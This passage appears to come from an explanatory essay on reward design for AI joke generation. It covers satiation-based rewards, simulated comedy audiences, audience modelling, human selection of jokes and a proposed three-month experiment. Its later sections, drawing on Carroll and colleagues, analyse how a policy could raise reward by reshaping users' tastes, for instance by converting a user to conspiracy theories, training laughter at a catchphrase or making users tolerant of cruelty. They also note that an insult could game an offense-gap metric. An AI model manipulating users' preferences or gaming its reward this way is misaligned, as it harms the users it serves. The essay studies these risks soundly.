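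Novelty is still some evidence of creativity. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, expert writers had about twice the odds of judging an expression creative when its word sequences were one standard deviation rarer, although they still rejected most rare expressions. About a quarter of the expressions they found creative were less rare than average, so a bonus for rare wording would undervalue those. In text from two open models, the odds that an expression fit its context fell by about 38% per standard deviation of rarity for the newer, larger model and by 16% for the other. Human writing showed no such effect. A bonus for rare wording might therefore make these models' writing less coherent.

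### Adding the audience's history

A simple novelty bonus doesn't allow for recovery, though a joke that would bore someone today might amuse them next month. The satiation model that Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues designed for recommendation systems can be adapted into a reward that includes both:

$$r(y,h)=b(y)-L\sum_i g^{\,d_i}\,\mathrm{sim}(y,y_i)$$

Here $b(y)$ is the joke's first-exposure rating, $y_i$ is a joke the user has already read, $d_i$ is how many jokes ago the user read it, and $\mathrm{sim}$ runs from 0 for unrelated jokes to 1 for identical ones. As before, $L$ is the value lost per unit of satiation and $g$ is the share of satiation that carries over.

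Suppose $L=4$ and $g=0.5$, and a joke has a first-exposure rating of 10 and a similarity of 0.9 to the joke just before it. Its reward is $10-4\times0.5\times0.9=8.2$, so an unrelated joke rated 8.5 would be better. If the similar joke had come ten jokes earlier, the reward would be almost 10.

To estimate $L$ and $g$, the developer needs reactions from people with different, randomly assigned histories. Otherwise, the people who have read the most jokes will often be the ones who like jokes most, and the reward model could learn that reading more jokes makes the next one funnier. Withholding some styles of joke from randomly chosen users for a few weeks would avoid this. Even then, the record would not include jokes that users heard from friends or from another chatbot. The result also depends on the measure of similarity, since embeddings can fail to capture how alike two puns on different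 topics feel.

Hong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Comedy Club*, tried a related method that puts the history in the prompt instead of the reward. They used GPT-4o-mini to simulate a comedy club with five performers, three critics, 26 audience members and a host. In each of 50 rounds, the performers wrote monologues on a new topic, and the critics and audience discussed them. The program saved useful comments and showed them to the performers in later rounds. A comparison version had the same topics and performers but no discussion.

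Five people compared 250 pairs of monologues, and a majority preferred the version with discussion in 75.6% of pairs. Average amusement was 2.85 out of 5 with discussion and 2.33 without. Aggressive humor also increased, from 2.26 to 2.69, while friendly humor barely changed.

This is good evidence that feedback from a simulated audience can improve comedy without retraining, but it doesn't show that the performers kept their audience from getting bored. The memory held comments rather than a record of what each listener had heard, and the human raters read the monologues in shuffled order. The comparison version received no advice, so general writing tips might have helped as much as the audience's reactions did.

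### Writing for a particular audience

*Who's Laughing Now?* (Loakman, Thorne and Lin, 2025), a survey of computational humor, recommends tailoring jokes to their audience. A sensitive topic can make a joke funnier to the people it is meant for, but it also increases the risk of offending others.

Tikhonov and Ivanov modeled particular audiences for their contest entry. A language model described how the jokes in each pair differed, and the researchers condensed the descriptions into 17 features, such as dark humor, exaggeration and wordplay. The language model then compared the two jokes on each feature, and a simple regression estimated how much each feature mattered to each audience. This method predicted 83% of choices on Reddit, 64% of choices by paid assessors and 77% of votes on the researchers' own website.

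Scoring each joke separately was less accurate, at 63%, 58% and 45%. Asking a language model which joke was better gave 41%, 32% and 37%, which is so far below guessing that this baseline may have been faulty. Tikhonov and Ivanov had planned to fit their model to the contest's audience, but they couldn't use votes from the trial phase to adjust their final selection, so they used the votes from their website instead.

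If an audience likes wordplay, such a model will keep choosing wordplay after the audience tires of it. A developer could fix this by lowering a user's weight on the wordplay feature each time that user reads a pun, then letting the weight recover.

In *HumorSkills*, Kim and Chilton built a system that writes image captions for members of Generation Z who like humor on Instagram. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 80 popular captions. For each new image, the system wrote 30 candidates, half about the image itself and half comparing it to familiar situations such as a breakup or a bad group project. A GPT-4o judge, set up to represent Generation Z taste, then chose five.

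In a survey of 32 people, these captions averaged 2.27 on a scale where 1 meant "not funny" and 3 meant "somewhat funny". GPT-4o's captions scored 0.21 lower, and the most popular captions on Instagram scored 0.08 higher. But the survey doesn't show that the system suited this audience in particular, because no older group rated the captions. Kim and Chilton also didn't measure originality. The highest-rated caption used current slang and a reference to the video game Minecraft, and the system would need new examples when either went out of fashion.

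In *The Parallax View*, Veale looks for jokes that divide two audiences. A language model estimates, from 0 to 100, how much a joke would offend fans of its topic and how much it would offend critics. The program keeps the joke if the fans' score is at least 20 points higher, and lowers this threshold by 10% after each batch so that milder topics also produce jokes. One joke that passed described a trip to IKEA as a great family activity "if you want to watch your parents get divorced." In a trial with 100 topics, GPT-4.1 wrote 2,658 jokes to get 1,000 that passed.

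Veale uses offense because language models overrate how funny jokes are but should be better at recognizing offense, since developers train them to avoid it. Veale hasn't yet tested whether people find the more divisive jokes funnier. Even if they do, the gap would be a risky training target. A plain insult also offends fans more than critics, so a policy could score well without telling any jokes.

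### Letting people choose

A person choosing from a model's candidates may already know what the audience heard last week, so nobody needs a formula for boredom. This can work even if many of the candidates are bad. Veale reports an earlier test in which a human judge found that 19.3% of a language model's jokes of suitable length were both new and at least moderately funny. If each joke independently has that chance of being good, someone who reads ten has an 88% chance of finding at least one good joke. Choosing the best of ten also moves the output distribution only about 1.4 nats from the original model's, so the text is unlikely to become strange.

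Kim and Chilton describe a study of live improvised comedy in which audiences rated jokes by GPT-4 nearly as highly as jokes by human comedians. The comedians chose and performed GPT-4's jokes, so the study is encouraging evidence for comedians working with a model but weak evidence about GPT-4 alone.

Letting the model choose seems to work less well. Veale describes a system by Morain and Ventura in which GPT-4o judged its own jokes and used the judgments to improve its prompt. GPT-4o rated the jokes higher than people did, and people preferred jokes from simple human-written prompts.

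Human selection takes time, and the selector can get bored before the audience does. An editor who has read 200 jokes may choose the strangest one because it is the only one that still surprises them. When users choose for themselves, ten jokes lose their novelty for them in the search for one they like. A reward model trained on these choices is another fixed scorer unless the data also include what each audience had already heard.

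### Rewarding future laughter

A developer could also reward the policy for how much a user laughs over the next several months. If overusing a style reduced later laughter, the policy could learn to stop using that style for a while, without anyone estimating $L$ or $g$. The reward would also reflect slow effects, like those in Google's long-run ad experiments, that don't show up in immediate reactions.

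The trouble is that a policy can increase future laughter either by telling better jokes or by changing what the user laughs at. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, analyze this incentive. They let the reward depend on the person's state of mind $\theta_t$ at step $t$, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and which the system can affect. Training on each reaction as it happens then maximizes

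$$\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

where $s_t$ is the situation and $a_t$ is the system's action.

In their main example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. The system gets a reward of −100 for showing him the first one, but this turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and the system then gets 100 for each further one. It gets 0 for leaving him alone. Over ten steps, a system that always shows him conspiracy theories gets $-100+9\times100=800$. Over two steps its total is 0, so converting Bob gives a higher total than leaving him alone only if there are at least three steps.

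The same numbers could describe a user who hates cruel jokes at first and then learns to enjoy them, or one who can't stand Stewart Lee's repetitive comedy at first and later loves it. Most people would be happier about the second change, but the reward is the same in both cases. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same mathematics can make the influence seem desirable.

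A policy might also learn to make its audience easier to please. If it could teach users to laugh at a catchphrase, it could get steady laughter without writing anything new.

### Which of a person's tastes should count?

One response is to reward only immediate reactions. The system then has no reason to convert Bob, because showing him the first conspiracy theory loses 100 points and the later gains don't count. But this gives up the benefit of planning ahead, and some kinds of influence still earn an immediate reward. Clickbait gets clicks right away, even though it later makes people trust the site less. Carroll and colleagues say that YouTube explored longer-term rewards partly to avoid this problem.

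Another reply is to choose more carefully which of Bob's tastes to use. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including these five:

| Taste used to score each action | What the best policy does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's taste at the time | Converts him if there are at least three steps | Rewards changing people |
| Bob's taste at the end | Converts him, even in one step | Ignores his original objection |
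| Bob's taste at the start | Leaves him alone | Can lock in a bad starting taste |
| The taste he would have had without the system | Leaves him alone | Gives up on helping him improve his tastes |
| Every taste he could come to have | Leaves him alone | Often allows the system to do nothing at all |

Using Bob's original taste seems safe in this example because he starts out disliking conspiracy theories. If he believed them when the developer measured his taste, the system would keep showing them even if he later changed his mind. Regular retraining might not help, because Bob would keep asking for more as long as he believed them. A comedy system that relied on original tastes would also never help anyone learn to like something they didn't like at first.

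A third objection is that the examples are too simple. Bob has only two possible states of mind, and the researchers chose the numbers. Carroll and colleagues accept that such examples show only that an objective can fail, and they call for studies with real people. They also note that people manage to help each other acceptably without a complete theory of how preferences should change. That is reassuring for most jokes, since learning to like puns does little harm, but less so for cruel jokes, because a system that uses them because they work could make users more tolerant of cruelty.

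Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model has no direct way to express what people want their future tastes to be. Developers could ask them. A user might want to understand Stewart Lee but not want to become someone who enjoys jokes about accident victims. Answers people give before using the system would be the most useful, because later answers might reflect its influence.

### A test over three months

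A larger version of the eight-week comparison proposed earlier could show whether refreshing the reward keeps people amused and whether it changes their taste. Researchers would recruit 1,200 volunteers, have them all rate the same human-written jokes, and ask what kinds of humor they would like to learn to enjoy. They would then randomly assign 300 people to each of four groups for 12 weeks:

| Group | Daily reading | New ratings for the reward model |
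|---|---|---|
| Fixed reward | Ten jokes | None |
| Refreshed by newcomers | Ten jokes | Every two weeks, from people who haven't read the model's jokes |
| Refreshed by readers | Ten jokes | Every two weeks, from the group itself, with a record of what each person has read |
| Unexposed | None | None |

All three policies would start from the same model and the same reward model. The two refreshed reward models would receive equal numbers of new ratings, so a difference between them would come from who did the rating, not the amount of data. The researchers should train several policies for each of the three rewards and divide the readers among those policies, because a single training run might go unusually well or badly.

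At the end, everyone would rate new jokes from all the policies, mixed with new human-written jokes, without being told who wrote them. As in the eight-week version, lower ratings from regular readers than from the unexposed group would mean the regular readers had tired of their policy's jokes. Retraining on newcomers' ratings might improve the jokes for the unexposed group but leave regular readers just as tired of them, which would mean it had fixed only the scorer. If the policy refreshed by readers kept its own readers more amused than the other two policies kept theirs, that would be good evidence for including exposure history in the reward.

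The human-written jokes would help reveal changes in taste because they wouldn't contain references that only regular readers understood. If regular readers rated the cruel ones higher than the unexposed group did, the system probably changed what they found funny, since the unexposed group would show how tastes changed over those 12 weeks without it. The answers from the first day would show whether people had wanted such a change.

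With 300 people in each group, the test could miss small effects. In one of Kim and Chilton's surveys, the standard deviation of raters' overall generosity was about 1.1 points. With that much variation, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.26 points between two groups. That is slightly more than the 0.21 points by which HumorSkills beat GPT-4o. Adjusting for each person's ratings on the first day would make smaller differences easier to detect.

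A month later, the researchers could ask everyone to rate another set of new jokes. If the regular readers' ratings had returned to the unexposed group's level, a rest would be enough to restore their amusement. If not, the model would have to write new kinds of jokes.
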